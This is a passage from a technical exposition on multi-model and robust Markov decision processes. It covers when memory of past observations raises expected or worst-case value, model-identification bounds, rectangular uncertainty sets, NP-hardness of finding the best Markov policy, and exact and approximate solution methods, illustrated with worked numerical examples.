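Both x and g depend on the weights. In Su and Petrik's example, g is min{2λ, 1 − λ}, the quantity that is halved in the proof's constant. The sacrifice x is 3λ − 1 when λ is above 1/3. When λ is lower, the risky action is better on average even for a single visit, so trying it requires no sacrifice.

| Weight of model 1 (λ) | Given up on the first try (x) | Gained per later visit (g) | History pays beyond, if c = 0 | History pays beyond, if c = 3 |
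|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 visit | 16 visits |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 visit | 5.5 visits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 visits | 8 visits |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8 visits | 23 visits |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 18 visits | 48 visits |

The break-even points for weights of 0.1 and 0.9 are far apart, even though both weights leave little doubt about the model. At 0.1 the decision maker would take the risky action anyway and only has to notice if it fails, while at 0.9 they have to try an action that will probably yield no reward.

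Using history can also take effort at every visit, such as the time needed to read a chart. If this subtracts k points per visit, in addition to the fixed c, then using history in the equal-weight example is worthwhile when n > (1 + c)/(0.5 − k). With c = 0, raising k from 0 to 0.25 moves the break-even point from 2 visits to 4. If k is 0.5 or more, using history is never worthwhile, because it loses at least as many points per visit as the knowledge gains.

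### Conditions for a worthwhile gain

Small changes to Su and Petrik's example, with equal weights and no cost of using history, can shrink the gain or remove it altogether.

Using history can help only if different models favor different actions. If the risky action earned 1.5 points in model 2 instead of 3, one try would still reveal the model, but the safe action would be best in both, so the information wouldn't change the decision. Whenever a single Markov policy is optimal in every model, the Markov value equals the known-model value and the gain is zero. Exploring can also take many visits to be worthwhile when the models disagree only slightly. If the risky action earns 2.1 points in model 2, knowing the model adds only 0.05 points per visit on average, while trying the risky action once loses 0.95, so exploring raises the expected total only if there are more than 20 visits.

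Observations must also distinguish the models early enough to influence later choices. Suppose the risky action leads to state 3 in both models, and the decision maker sees no payments until the end of the run. The history then contains no evidence about the model, and the history value falls to the Markov value of 2n. The known-model value is still 2.5n, so the upper bound on the gain can be large even when the gain is zero. If the result of a trial becomes visible only after the tenth visit, a decision maker who plays safe until then needs more than 11 visits to benefit from the trial.

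History-dependent policies have no advantage over Markov policies, even when evidence arrives early, if the current state preserves that evidence. Suppose the result of a risky action determined which of two permanently marked copies of state 1 the system returned to. A Markov policy could then also earn 2.5n − 1.

Exploring helps only if enough decisions remain after the evidence arrives. With one visit, exploring loses half a point, and with two it breaks even. Short horizons may be one reason Steimle found only small gains on randomly generated problems. Discounting has a similar effect, and Su and Petrik note that their framework can include it by scaling down later rewards. If each visit counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, exploring loses half a point at the first visit and gains at most 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 points over all later visits. The net gain therefore never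 exceeds 4 points, however long the run, so a history-dependent policy has no net benefit if it carries a fixed penalty of 4 points or more.

Finally, history helps only if the decision maker can recover what exploration loses. If the risky action loses 20 points in model 1 instead of earning nothing, a trial loses 10.5 points on average compared with playing safe, and using history is better only beyond 22 visits. A longer horizon makes up for such a loss but may not make up for permanent damage. Suppose the system can never leave state 3 and earns nothing there. Taking the risky action from the first visit then earns 0 in model 1 and 3n in model 2, or 1.5n on average, compared with 2n for playing safe. Exploring later is also worse than playing safe, so even a decision maker who can remember everything should never explore.

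This last condition does not apply when evidence arrives whatever the decision maker does, as in the six-state example, or when the action that reveals the model is also the best one for the current period.

### How many noisy observations are needed

In Su and Petrik's example, one observation reveals which model is true. Usually an observation only shifts the belief, and the number of observations needed to identify the model depends on how much the models' predictions differ. A common measure of this difference is the total variation distance δ, the largest gap between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.7 in one model and 0.3 in the other, δ is 0.4.

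Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, study multi-model MDPs under the name "latent MDPs". They assume that every pair of models differs by at least δ in its predictions for every state and action, so the decision maker gets evidence whatever they do. After k transitions, the decision maker names the model with the highest belief. The probability that this is the wrong model is at most

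M · exp(−δ²k/2).

Observing k = 2 ln(M/ε)/δ² transitions is enough to bring this bound down to ε. The δ is squared because the expected numbers of successes in k attempts under two models differ by an amount proportional to kδ, while the random variation around each is proportional to √k. The difference is large compared with the variation only when k is large compared with 1/δ².

The next table applies this to the earlier example with actions A and B, for three pairs of success probabilities. The target is a 5% chance of naming the wrong model.

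| Success probabilities | δ | Enough by the bound | Actually needed | Expected successes lost to learning in an unlimited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.4 | 47 | about 15 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 185 | about 65 | 2.5 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 738 | about 270 | 5 |

Halving δ roughly quadruples the number of observations. The number of models matters much less, because the bound grows only with its logarithm. With δ = 0.4, going from 2 models to 200 raises the bound only from 47 to 104 observations.

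Total variation distance sometimes gives a poor estimate of how long learning takes. Suppose an outcome is impossible in model 1 and has probability 0.1 in model 2. Here δ is 0.1, as in the last row of the table, but a single occurrence proves that model 2 is true. If the outcome fails to appear in 22 trials, the decision maker can name model 1, and the overall chance of error is just under 5%. Chen and colleagues also use the Bhattacharyya divergence, −log Σ√(p(x)q(x)) for distributions p and q, which captures this difference. It is about ten times larger for the impossible outcome than for an outcome with probability 0.55 in one model and 0.45 in the other. They apply it to whole sequences of states and actions under a given policy, which covers problems where only some actions are informative.

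History can be useful even before a decision maker is nearly certain which model is correct. In the A/B example with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a single result raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.58. The last column of the table gives the total shortfall from the known-model value for someone who always picks the action that suits the more likely model. This shortfall is 1/(2δ), so with δ = 0.4, having to learn the model reduces the total by only 1.25 successes, even in an endless run.

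In the same example, the state holds only the last result, so a Markov policy's chance of success on any attempt is at most 0.58, while the history-dependent policy's chance approaches 0.7. The loss from using a Markov policy is therefore at least 0.12n − 1.17 over n attempts, and it grows linearly even though no single observation is conclusive.

Noise is a greater obstacle when each observation means giving up reward. In the equal-weight example with safe and risky actions, suppose the rewards are hidden until the end and the state that follows a risky action points to the true model only 70% of the time. A decision maker who commits to 15 risky tries, to be about 95% sure, gives up 7.5 points before starting to benefit and comes out ahead only with 33 visits or more. A more flexible plan is to try the risky action once, repeat it only if the result points to model 2, and keep it permanently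 only if the second result does too. That plan comes out ahead with 5 visits, because it usually abandons a bad action quickly and allows a larger risk of error.

In heart disease prevention, the evidence about which source is right is much weaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one source puts a patient's yearly risk of a stroke or coronary event at 1% and the other at 2%. Twenty years without an event would raise the probability that the first source is right only from 0.5 to 0.55. An event would be stronger evidence, but in Steimle's model it ends the run, so no decisions remain. She considers Bayesian updating unsuitable for the medical problems she studies, and distinguishes them from problems with horizons long enough for estimates to converge.

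## When the aim is to do well in the worst case

A decision maker who has no good reason to choose any particular weights can use a worst-case objective instead. The problem is then a robust MDP. It has an uncertainty set, which is a finite or infinite set of models that the decision maker considers possible. Call a policy's value in its least favourable model its guarantee. The decision maker looks for the policy with the highest guarantee,

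max over π of min over m of vₘ(π),

where m runs over the uncertainty set.

The decision maker first commits to a complete policy, and the worst model for that policy then applies for the whole run. Researchers often picture an adversary who reads the policy and picks the model. The adversary can't foresee the policy's random draws or control chance within the model, so a guarantee is an expected value.

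### How learning raises a guarantee

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément gives a small example in which learning nearly doubles the guarantee. The system starts in a hub, where the decision maker chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, but the decision maker doesn't know which is which. In model 1 the first action leads to the good state, and in model 2 the second does. From either state the system returns to the hub in the next period, earning 1 point if it leaves the good state and nothing if it leaves the bad one. The run never ends. A discount factor g, between 0 and 1, multiplies rewards once for each period that passes before they arrive.

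A decision maker who knew the model would earn g + g³ + g⁵ + … = g/(1 − g²). A stationary policy that takes the first action with probability x earns x times this total in model 1 and 1 − x times it in model 2. Its guarantee is the smaller of the two, which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals half of g/(1 − g²). Varying x with the date cannot improve on this, because the chances of success in the two models sum to 1 at each visit. The two values of any Markov policy therefore sum to g/(1 − g²), and the smaller one is at most half of that.

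Now suppose that the decision maker tosses a coin only at the first visit. If the chosen action leads to the good state, they repeat it forever, and otherwise they switch to the other one for good. In either model the first visit succeeds with probability 1/2 and every later visit succeeds for certain, which guarantees

g/2 + g³ + g⁵ + … = g(1/2 + g²/(1 − g²)).

At g = 0.9, the best Markov policy guarantees about 2.37 and the learner guarantees about 4.29, compared with 4.74 for someone who knows the model. No policy can guarantee more than the learner does, because any policy's first choice succeeds with probability at most 1/2 in one of the two models.

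With equal weights, the Markov value and the history value are the same two numbers. The smallest of several values is also their smallest weighted average, so a policy's guarantee is its weighted value under the weights that are worst for it. Grand-Clément shows that the combinations of values that history-dependent policies can attain form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also attainable. By the minimax theorem, the best guarantee then equals the history value under the weights that make it lowest. Here the lowest value comes from equal weights, since any others would allow a better first guess.

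### When memory adds nothing

Using history cannot raise the guarantee if the best policy for some model does worst under that same model. In Steimle's figures for women, the best plan for ACC/AHA gains least when ACC/AHA is right, so it guarantees a gain of 205.2 QALYs per 1,000 patients. No policy, even one that uses the patient's history, gains more than that if ACC/AHA is right, so no policy has a higher guarantee. This conclusion depends on measuring gains over no treatment. If the doctor counted total QALYs instead, and the best plan for Framingham did worst under Framingham, then no policy would have a higher guarantee than the Framingham plan.

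Neither model in the hub example is the worst case for its own best policy, but a larger uncertainty set can include a model that is. Suppose the first action leads to the good state with a fixed probability p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the second with probability 1 − p. The set then includes p = 1/2, where every policy earns 2.37 because both actions have the same effect. A policy that tosses a coin at every visit earns 2.37 in every model in the set, so using history no longer improves the worst case.

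This is a case of a general theorem. If an uncertainty set is closed, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy has the highest guarantee among all policies, including history-dependent ones. "S-rectangular" means that the adversary can choose the transition probabilities in each state separately, which is what "rectangular" has meant so far.

Grand-Clément's proof treats each state as a small game, with the values of the possible next states held fixed. The decision maker chooses action probabilities and the adversary chooses transition probabilities. Convexity ensures that each game has a solution from which neither side can gain by deviating. Rectangularity lets the adversary combine its choices for separate states into a single model. That model is an ordinary MDP, so a history-dependent policy can earn no more in it than the best stationary policy, and therefore cannot have a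 higher guarantee.

The original two-model set is already s-rectangular because only the hub has uncertain transitions. It is not convex, and the gain of 1.92 depends on that.

Convexity is unnecessary when the set is sa-rectangular, meaning the adversary can also choose separately for each action in a state. The adversary can then make every action as bad as possible without knowing which one the policy will take, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. In the hub example, the adversary could then make both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy would have a guarantee of zero.

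Learning can be useful even when it does not raise the guarantee. With p anywhere from 0 to 1, the policy that tosses a coin once and then follows the first result guarantees 2.37, the same as tossing a coin at every visit. If p is 0.9, the learning policy earns about 3.60, while tossing a coin at every visit still earns 2.37. The worst-case objective ranks the two policies equally, although the learning policy does better in every model but one, where they tie.

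### Linked uncertainty

When the uncertainty in different states is linked, backward induction can give the wrong answer. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the system starts in one of two states with equal probability, and the decision maker acts once. The same unknown p, between 0 and 1, applies in both states. In the first state, the best action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In the second, the decision maker can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1.

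Always playing safe in the second state guarantees only 0 overall, with the worst case at p = 1. Taking the gamble half the time earns ½(1 − p) + ¼(2p − 1) = ¼ whatever p is. The gamble is a hedge because its payoff is highest when the first state's payoff is lowest. But a decision maker who recalculates the worst case after reaching the second state will refuse the gamble, because it could lose 1 point. Backward induction also rejects the gamble, so it guarantees 0 instead of ¼.

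Learning can help even when a linked set is convex. Grand-Clément describes a system with two states in which the next state is the first one with probability p, whatever the current state and action. Each period, the decision maker guesses whether the system will stay or move. Guessing "stay" gives a reward of 0 if right and −1 if wrong, while guessing "move" gives 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Guessing "stay" with probability 2/3 gives the best guarantee of any stationary policy, an expected reward of −1/3 per period for every p, or −3.33 in total at a discount factor of 0.9.

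A learner can follow that policy for two periods, note which state the system entered after the first period, and then always bet that the system will go to that state next. This guarantees −2.66. A Markov policy can improve on −3.33 by using the date, but it can't guarantee more than −3. This is because a policy's guarantee can't exceed its average, and if p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, every Markov policy earns at most 0 in the first period and exactly −1/3 on average in each later one.

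The gain disappears if rewards depend only on the current state and action. Actions don't affect the next state in this system, so the decision maker should then take whichever action has the higher immediate reward. More generally, *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) finds that rectangular sets are the only ones that dynamic programming can handle for all possible rewards. Some linked sets also allow it when rewards don't depend on the next state, but the modeller can then replace them with equivalent rectangular sets.

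### A fixed model or a changing one

An adversary who can change the model during the run removes the benefit of learning. Grand-Clément considers several versions. In Model 1, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities each period after seeing the current state and action. In Model 2, it sees the state but must choose before the decision maker acts. In both versions, a stationary policy has the best worst-case performance, even if the original set of models is neither convex nor rectangular.

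As with a model redrawn each year, past transitions provide no evidence about the future. Whenever the system returns to a state, the adversary has the same options as before, so the decision maker faces the same problem. The transition probabilities in different states are also no longer linked, because the adversary can use one model in one state and another model in the next.

In the hub example, using history no longer improves the guarantee under Model 2, because the adversary can decide at each visit which action is right. Tossing a coin every time still succeeds half the time and guarantees 2.37, and no policy guarantees more. The learner's guarantee falls from 4.29 to 0.45, because its actions are predictable after the first visit and the adversary can make every one of them fail. Under Model 1, the adversary sees the chosen action before deciding where it leads, so no policy guarantees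 anything.

In a third version, the adversary must choose before seeing the current state, and the best policy may then depend on the period. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the decision maker should take the first action with probability 5/8 in the first period and 1/2 after that. This guarantees 5/16, while the best stationary policy guarantees 3/10.

These results are for an infinite horizon with discounting. They also hold for a fixed number of periods, with Markov policies in place of stationary ones, if each date has its own copy of the states. Rectangularity is then a stronger assumption, because the adversary must be able to choose separately for each copy. With two visits to the hub, a rectangular set must include cases where the first action is right at one visit and wrong at the other. If the model is fixed, the same action is right both times, so the set isn't rectangular.

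A multi-model MDP links the dates in this way, so history can still raise the guarantee. Over n visits to the hub without discounting, the learner guarantees n − 1/2, while the best Markov policy guarantees n/2. If the right action can change between visits, no policy guarantees more than n/2. When the set is rectangular across dates, it doesn't matter whether it is convex, because the system visits each copy at most once. The expected total is therefore linear in that copy's transition probabilities, so mixtures don't help the adversary.

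### Uncertainty with a budget

A rectangular set can be too pessimistic, because it allows all the uncertain probabilities to take their worst values at once. Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed an approach called "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", which limits the number of departures from a nominal model, the modeller's best estimate. In the adaptive version, the adversary can depart from the nominal probabilities at most K times during a run, and the decision maker sees each departure. The past matters because each departure leaves the adversary with fewer, but the decision maker only has to keep count of them.

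For example, a fruit grower expects at most one frost in two seasons. A frost in the first season costs 5, and the grower can't prevent the damage. In the second season, covers cost 1 and prevent all damage, while a frost without covers costs 10. A grower who remembers the first season buys covers only if that season had no frost, and loses at most 5. A grower who ignores the first season could lose 6 by always buying covers or 10 by never buying them. Buying them with probability 1/2 limits the expected loss to 5.5, which is the best a grower can do without memory.

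The idea extends to k-rectangular sets. In these sets, the transition probabilities chosen in some states may restrict the choices in the others, but any group of remaining states has at most k possible sets of choices. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, and a budget of K departures gives k = K + 1, because anywhere from 0 to K departures may remain. Adding a label for the current set of choices to the state multiplies the number of states by at most k, and a Markov policy in the enlarged state is then optimal.

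An important limitation, as Grand-Clément points out, is that the decision maker must observe the transition probabilities the adversary chose, not just the resulting states. The grower can see a frost, but if a poor harvest could be due to either a departure or ordinary bad luck, the grower may not know how much of the budget remains.

A budget can also limit how many states depart from the nominal model permanently. The gain from history can then grow with the horizon. Suppose that a firm places n orders, one at a time, with any of m suppliers. At most k of the suppliers are unreliable, and these never deliver. The state doesn't record which suppliers have failed. A Markov policy can do no better than spread its orders evenly, which guarantees n(1 − k/m) deliveries. A firm that remembers failures can stay with a supplier until it fails and then move to an untried one. It loses at most one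 order to each unreliable supplier, so it guarantees n − k deliveries. The gain is at least

k(n/m − 1).

With five suppliers, one of them unreliable, the guarantees are 16 and 19 deliveries for 20 orders, and 80 and 99 for 100 orders.

In the adaptive version, a budget of k would mean that at most k orders could fail in total. The firm could then place every order with the same supplier and still guarantee n − k deliveries without remembering anything.

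### Why randomizing can raise a guarantee

Randomizing can raise the best guarantee, though it is never needed to reach the best weighted value. Mixing two policies averages their values in each model, and the lowest of these averages can be higher than the lowest value of either policy. The table shows this for the hub example with a fixed model and g = 0.9.

| Policy | First action is right | Second action is right | Guarantee |
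|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 4.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with the first | 2.62 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Toss a coin at every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Try the first action, then adapt | 4.74 | 3.84 | 3.84 |
| Toss a coin once, then adapt | 4.29 | 4.29 | 4.29 |

A stationary policy that doesn't randomize guarantees nothing, whereas a policy that learns loses only 0.45 points, the value of half a success at the first visit. Alternating between the actions according to the time step achieves most of what repeatedly tossing a coin does.

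The best guarantee from a randomized policy can exceed the best from a deterministic policy by an unlimited factor. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, give an example in which taking each of two actions with probability 1/2 guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, but every deterministic policy guarantees 0.

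Randomizing helps because the adversary must choose without knowing which action will be drawn. It brings no benefit with sa-rectangular sets, where the adversary can make each action as bad as possible separately. With closed, convex s-rectangular sets, the decision maker never needs to randomize over more than d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of the set of transition probabilities available to the adversary there. If p is the only unknown, two actions are enough. The best probabilities can be irrational. In a two-state example with simple numbers, Grand-Clément finds that the best policy takes an action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

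Some decision makers can't randomize, or don't want to. Wu and colleagues mention supply chains whose layout is hard to change, and hospitals that could face legal liability for choosing treatments at random. Randomizing also protects the decision maker only until the action is drawn. Someone who has randomly drawn the first action at the hub faces the same risk as someone who chose it.

### Reasons to remember when the model is known

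Remembering the past can help even when there is nothing to learn about the model, for example when the decision maker cares about some feature of the total reward other than its expected value. Suppose that the first period gives 1 or 2 points with equal probability. In the second period, the decision maker can take a safe 1 point or a gamble that gives 2 points with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. All the probabilities are known, and the state in the second period does not record the first reward.

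The decision maker must have at least a 0.75 probability of finishing with 3 or more points. A Markov policy that always plays safe reaches 3 points with probability 0.5, one that always gambles reaches it with probability 0.6, and mixing the two gives a probability in between. A policy that remembers the first payment can play safe after 2 points and gamble after 1. It reaches the target with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so it meets the constraint, which no Markov policy can do.

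A penalty on variance can have the same effect. If the decision maker subtracts 0.2 times the variance of the total from its expected value, the history-dependent policy, with mean 2.6 and variance 0.64, scores 2.6 − 0.2 × 0.64 = 2.472. The best Markov policy scores 2.458. The first payment matters because the variance of the total depends on how the second payment varies with the first. In both cases, a Markov policy would be sufficient if the state included the running total. Adding a belief about the model would not help, because only one model is possible.

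Some measures of risk turn a problem with a known model into a robust one. One example is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Grand-Clément shows that applying it to the total reward is equivalent to facing an adversary who can raise the probability of any complete path by a factor of up to 1/α. Because this limit applies to the path as a whole, the best action can depend on how much of the allowed increase the adversary has already used.

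The decision maker could instead apply the measure separately in each period, to the current reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state. The adversary then has a separate limit each period, the uncertainty is sa-rectangular, and some deterministic Markov policy is optimal. The drawback is that two plans with the same distribution of total reward may receive different scores because their rewards arrive at different times.

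## Finding the best Markov policy

Some deterministic Markov policy always attains the Markov value, so it is enough to choose one action for each state and date. With S states, A actions and T periods, there are A^(S·T) such policies. Backward induction quickly finds the best one in a known model, but with several models it can pick the wrong policy.

### Why the best policy need not randomize

Take any Markov policy π, randomized or not. Let bₜ(s, m) be the probability, calculated before the run begins, that model m is true and the system will be in state s at date t. Let qₜ(s, a, m) be the expected reward from date t onward if m is true and the decision maker takes action a in state s at date t, then follows π. For any date t,

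W(π) = Cₜ + Σₛ Σₐ πₜ(a | s) · [ Σₘ bₜ(s, m) · qₜ(s, a, m) ],

where πₜ(a | s) is the probability of taking a in s at date t, and Cₜ is the expected reward before that date.

Cₜ and bₜ depend only on the rules for earlier dates, and qₜ depends only on the rules for later ones. With all the other rules fixed, the weighted value is therefore linear in the rule for date t. In each state, that rule averages the bracketed numbers over the actions, and an average is never higher than the largest number in it. Always taking the action with the largest bracketed number is therefore at least as good as any other rule for that date.

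If we make this replacement at one date after another, recalculating b and q each time, we turn any randomized Markov policy into a deterministic one that is at least as good. There are only finitely many deterministic Markov policies, so one of them is best. The argument does not work for a worst-case objective, because the minimum of several linear functions is not linear. *Linear Programming for Decision Processes with Partial Information* (2018) gives the same result for general finite-horizon POMDPs when the policy may use only the latest observation.

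In infinite-horizon POMDPs, however, the best randomized stationary policy can be better than the best deterministic one by an unlimited factor. Suppose that one of two keys opens a door, with equal weights, and that a person may try one key per period. The state records only whether the door is open. A deterministic stationary policy tries the same key forever and succeeds with probability 1/2. A policy that picks the first key with probability x at every try opens the door within two tries with probability

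1 − ½[x² + (1 − x)²],

which is 0.5 at x = 0 or x = 1 but 0.75 at x = 1/2. Given enough time, tossing a coin opens the door almost surely. With M keys, the deterministic policy succeeds with probability only 1/M, while random choice still succeeds in the end.

The expression contains squares because the same x applies to both tries. The proof above doesn't cover stationary policies, because it changes the rule at one date and leaves the others alone. A Markov policy can use the date, so it can try the first key in period 1 and the second in period 2. This always opens the door without randomizing, so in this example it does better than a stationary policy that randomizes.

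Finding the best stationary policy is also harder mathematically. In a known MDP, linear constraints describe how often a policy can visit each state and take each action. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) shows that these constraints are polynomial under partial observation. In *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes*, Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton (2021) search only among deterministic stationary policies because these are easy to implement and interpret. The door example shows that this restriction can lead to much worse performance.

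### Why backward induction goes wrong

The bracket in the formula for W(π) also shows why the best Markov policy is hard to find. To choose an action at date t, the decision maker needs both q, which depends on later rules, and b, which depends on earlier ones. When backward induction reaches date t, q is known but b is not. This doesn't matter when the model is known, because b multiplies every action's value in a given state by the same number.

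In a small example with invented numbers, a machine is either in good order or worn, and its owner can't see which. In the first week the owner runs it fast or slowly, and running it slowly saves fuel worth 0.5 points. An alarm may then go off. In the second week the owner either runs the machine again or overhauls it.

| | Good order (weight 0.7) | Worn (weight 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of alarm after a fast week | 0.1 | 0.8 |
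| Chance of alarm after a slow week | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Points for running in week 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Points for overhauling in week 2 | 6 | 6 |

If the alarm goes off after a fast first week, the machine is worn with probability 0.24/(0.07 + 0.24), or about 0.77. Running it is worth about 2.3 points and overhauling it is worth 6, so the owner should overhaul it. After a slow week the alarm is uninformative, so the probability that the machine is worn is still 0.3. Running it is worth 7, so the owner should run it. The state and the date are the same in both cases, but the right action depends on the speed chosen a week earlier.

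The owner can act on this without remembering the speed, because a deterministic policy already fixes it. Planning is difficult because backward induction has to choose the second week's rule before the first week's, when it is still unclear what the alarm will mean.

The usual recursion can fail even when there are no decisions to make. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that earns 1 point per period until it ends. In each period it continues with a fixed but unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, the expected total is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. If the recursion were valid, this total would equal 1 plus the product of the discount factor, the average chance of continuing, and the total itself. But 1 + ½ × ½ × 1.386 is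 only about 1.347. The recursion's result is too low because a process that survives one period probably has a high X, so its expected total from then on is about 1.545, not 1.386.

Benyamine and colleagues also ask which objectives allow the recursion in discounted problems with a fixed unknown model. Among objectives that depend only on the distribution of a policy's value across the models and never favour values that are certain to be lower, only the worst case and the best case qualify. The average fails even under rectangular uncertainty, since their example has only one uncertain state. It does qualify if the model is redrawn at random every period. A recursion over a larger state, such as one that includes the belief, remains possible.

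### A proof that the problem is hard

Finding the best Markov policy is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Le Tallec proved this first, and Steimle, Kaufman and Denton later found the same proof independently. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄", the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

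The proof turns each variable into a date and each clause into a model. At date i the system is in a state called "variable i", where the decision maker chooses true or false. In the model for "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄", choosing true at variable 1 leads to the state "satisfied", where the system stays until the end. Choosing false leads to variable 2. At variable 2, choosing false leads to "satisfied" and choosing true leads to variable 3. Variable 3 doesn't appear in the clause, so both choices there lead to variable 4. A run earns 1 point if it reaches "satisfied" and nothing if it passes the last variable without doing so.

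The state at variable i is the same whichever clause is the true model, so a deterministic Markov policy must give the same answer there under every clause. Such a policy is an assignment of true and false to the variables. Its weighted value is the total weight of the clauses that the assignment makes true, which is 1 exactly when it satisfies them all. A fast algorithm for finding the best Markov policy would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

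Guaranteeing a good approximation can also be hard. With equal weights, the Markov value in these problems is the largest share of clauses that any assignment satisfies. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of that share above 7/8 unless P = NP.

History doesn't help in these problems, because under a deterministic policy there is only one way to reach variable i. The difficulty therefore comes from having to use the same actions in every model, and allowing history-dependent policies doesn't remove it. Finding the best history-dependent policy is PSPACE-hard in general, which is believed to be worse than NP-hard. The proof needs one model for each clause, so it doesn't show that problems with two or three models are hard. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch proved that the infinite-horizon problem with stationary policies is also NP-hard.

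### Exact methods

One way to find the best policy for certain is a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable xₜ(s, a) is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s at date t and 0 if it doesn't. A second set of variables, vₜ(s, m), gives the policy's value from that point on in model m. The program maximizes

Σₘ Σₛ λₘ · μₘ(s) · v₁(s, m),

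where μₘ(s) is the probability of starting in s under model m. Exactly one x must be 1 in each state at each date, and for every model, state, action and date,

vₜ(s, m) ≤ rₘ(s, a) + Σⱼ pₘ(j | s, a) · vₜ₊₁(j, m) + K · (1 − xₜ(s, a)),

with the final reward as an upper limit on v after the last decision.

K is a large constant. When x is 1, the last term vanishes, so v can't exceed the value of the chosen action. When x is 0, the constraint is so loose that it has no effect. The same x appears in the constraints for all the models, so they must share a policy. If each model had its own x, the program would solve each model separately and return the known-model value.

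Solvers usually begin by allowing fractional values of x, which gives an upper bound on the answer. A large K can make this bound far too high, because if two actions each have x = 1/2, both of their constraints loosen by K/2. For each state, K can be set to the gap between the best and worst values still attainable from that state, which backward induction can compute separately in each model. The program also grows quickly, because every combination of health state, current drugs and visit needs a variable for each available action, and the heart disease model has more than 80,000 such combinations.

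*Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models of the Parameters* (Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2021) splits the program into a main problem, which contains the policy, and one small problem per model. Each time solving the main problem produces a candidate policy, the method evaluates it in every model and adds a constraint for each model in which the main problem overestimated its value. The constraint for model m limits the value of any other policy to the candidate's value plus K times the expected number of dates at which the two policies would choose different actions if the candidate were followed. Generating each constraint takes time proportional to T·S² and doesn't require solving a linear program.

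*Linear Programming for Decision Processes with Partial Information* uses the probabilities of states and actions, instead of values, as its variables. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the program can rule out an action without the large constant K. *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) adds inequalities that every genuine policy satisfies, which tightens the upper bound. Both papers cover general POMDPs, which include multi-model MDPs.

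Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues also propose a branch-and-bound method that needs no integer program. It starts with the best policy for each model separately, then requires the same action in every model, one state and date at a time. Once some actions are fixed, backward induction finds the best completion for each model separately. The weighted average of these completions' values is an upper bound on the value of any policy that contains the fixed actions. If this bound is no higher than the value of a complete policy already found, the method discards the branch.

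In the machine problem, the owner makes three choices: the speed in week 1, what to do if the alarm is silent, and what to do if it goes off. The table gives the bounds when the method fixes the choices in that order.

| Actions fixed so far | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| None | 9.30 |
| Slow | 9.30 |
| Slow, run if silent | 7.86 |
| Slow, overhaul if silent | 7.06 |
| Fast | 8.80 |
| Fast, overhaul if silent | 6.28 |
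| Fast, run if silent | 8.44 |
| Fast, run if silent, run if alarm | 7.00 (complete policy) |
| Fast, run if silent, overhaul if alarm | 8.16 (complete policy) |

For example, with "fast, run if silent" fixed, a good machine can still run after an alarm and earns 10. A worn one can be overhauled after an alarm, which earns 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. The bound is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4.8 = 8.44. The last policy in the table earns 8.16, more than the bound on every remaining branch, so it is the best Markov policy.

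The order in which the method fixes actions affects how soon it can discard branches. If it had fixed the action after an alarm before the action after silence, the two slow branches would have had bounds of 8.94 and 8.74, and it could not have discarded either so soon. The method can branch where the models' optimal actions differ most, or it can fix early dates first, which lets it reuse each model's values for later dates. In the worst case, the running time is proportional to M·T·S²·A^(S·T+1), which is linear in the number of models but exponential in the number of states and dates. Steimle and colleagues found that branch and bound outperformed the integer programs in their tests.

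The method also works for a worst-case or regret objective if it calculates the bound differently, but it considers only deterministic policies.

### Two quick approximations

The simplest approximation averages the models' transition probabilities and rewards using the weights, then solves the result as an ordinary MDP. Su and Petrik call this the Mean Value Problem. With a fixed model, it can misjudge the value of even a single course of action.

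Suppose a treatment has two steps and cures the patient only if both succeed, and a cure is worth 1 point. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 in one model and 0.1 in the other, and the models are equally likely. In the average model each step succeeds with probability 0.5, so the treatment appears to be worth 0.25. Its true worth is ½(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41, because if the first step succeeds, the second probably will too. If the alternative is a guaranteed 0.3 points, the average-model method wrongly rejects the treatment.

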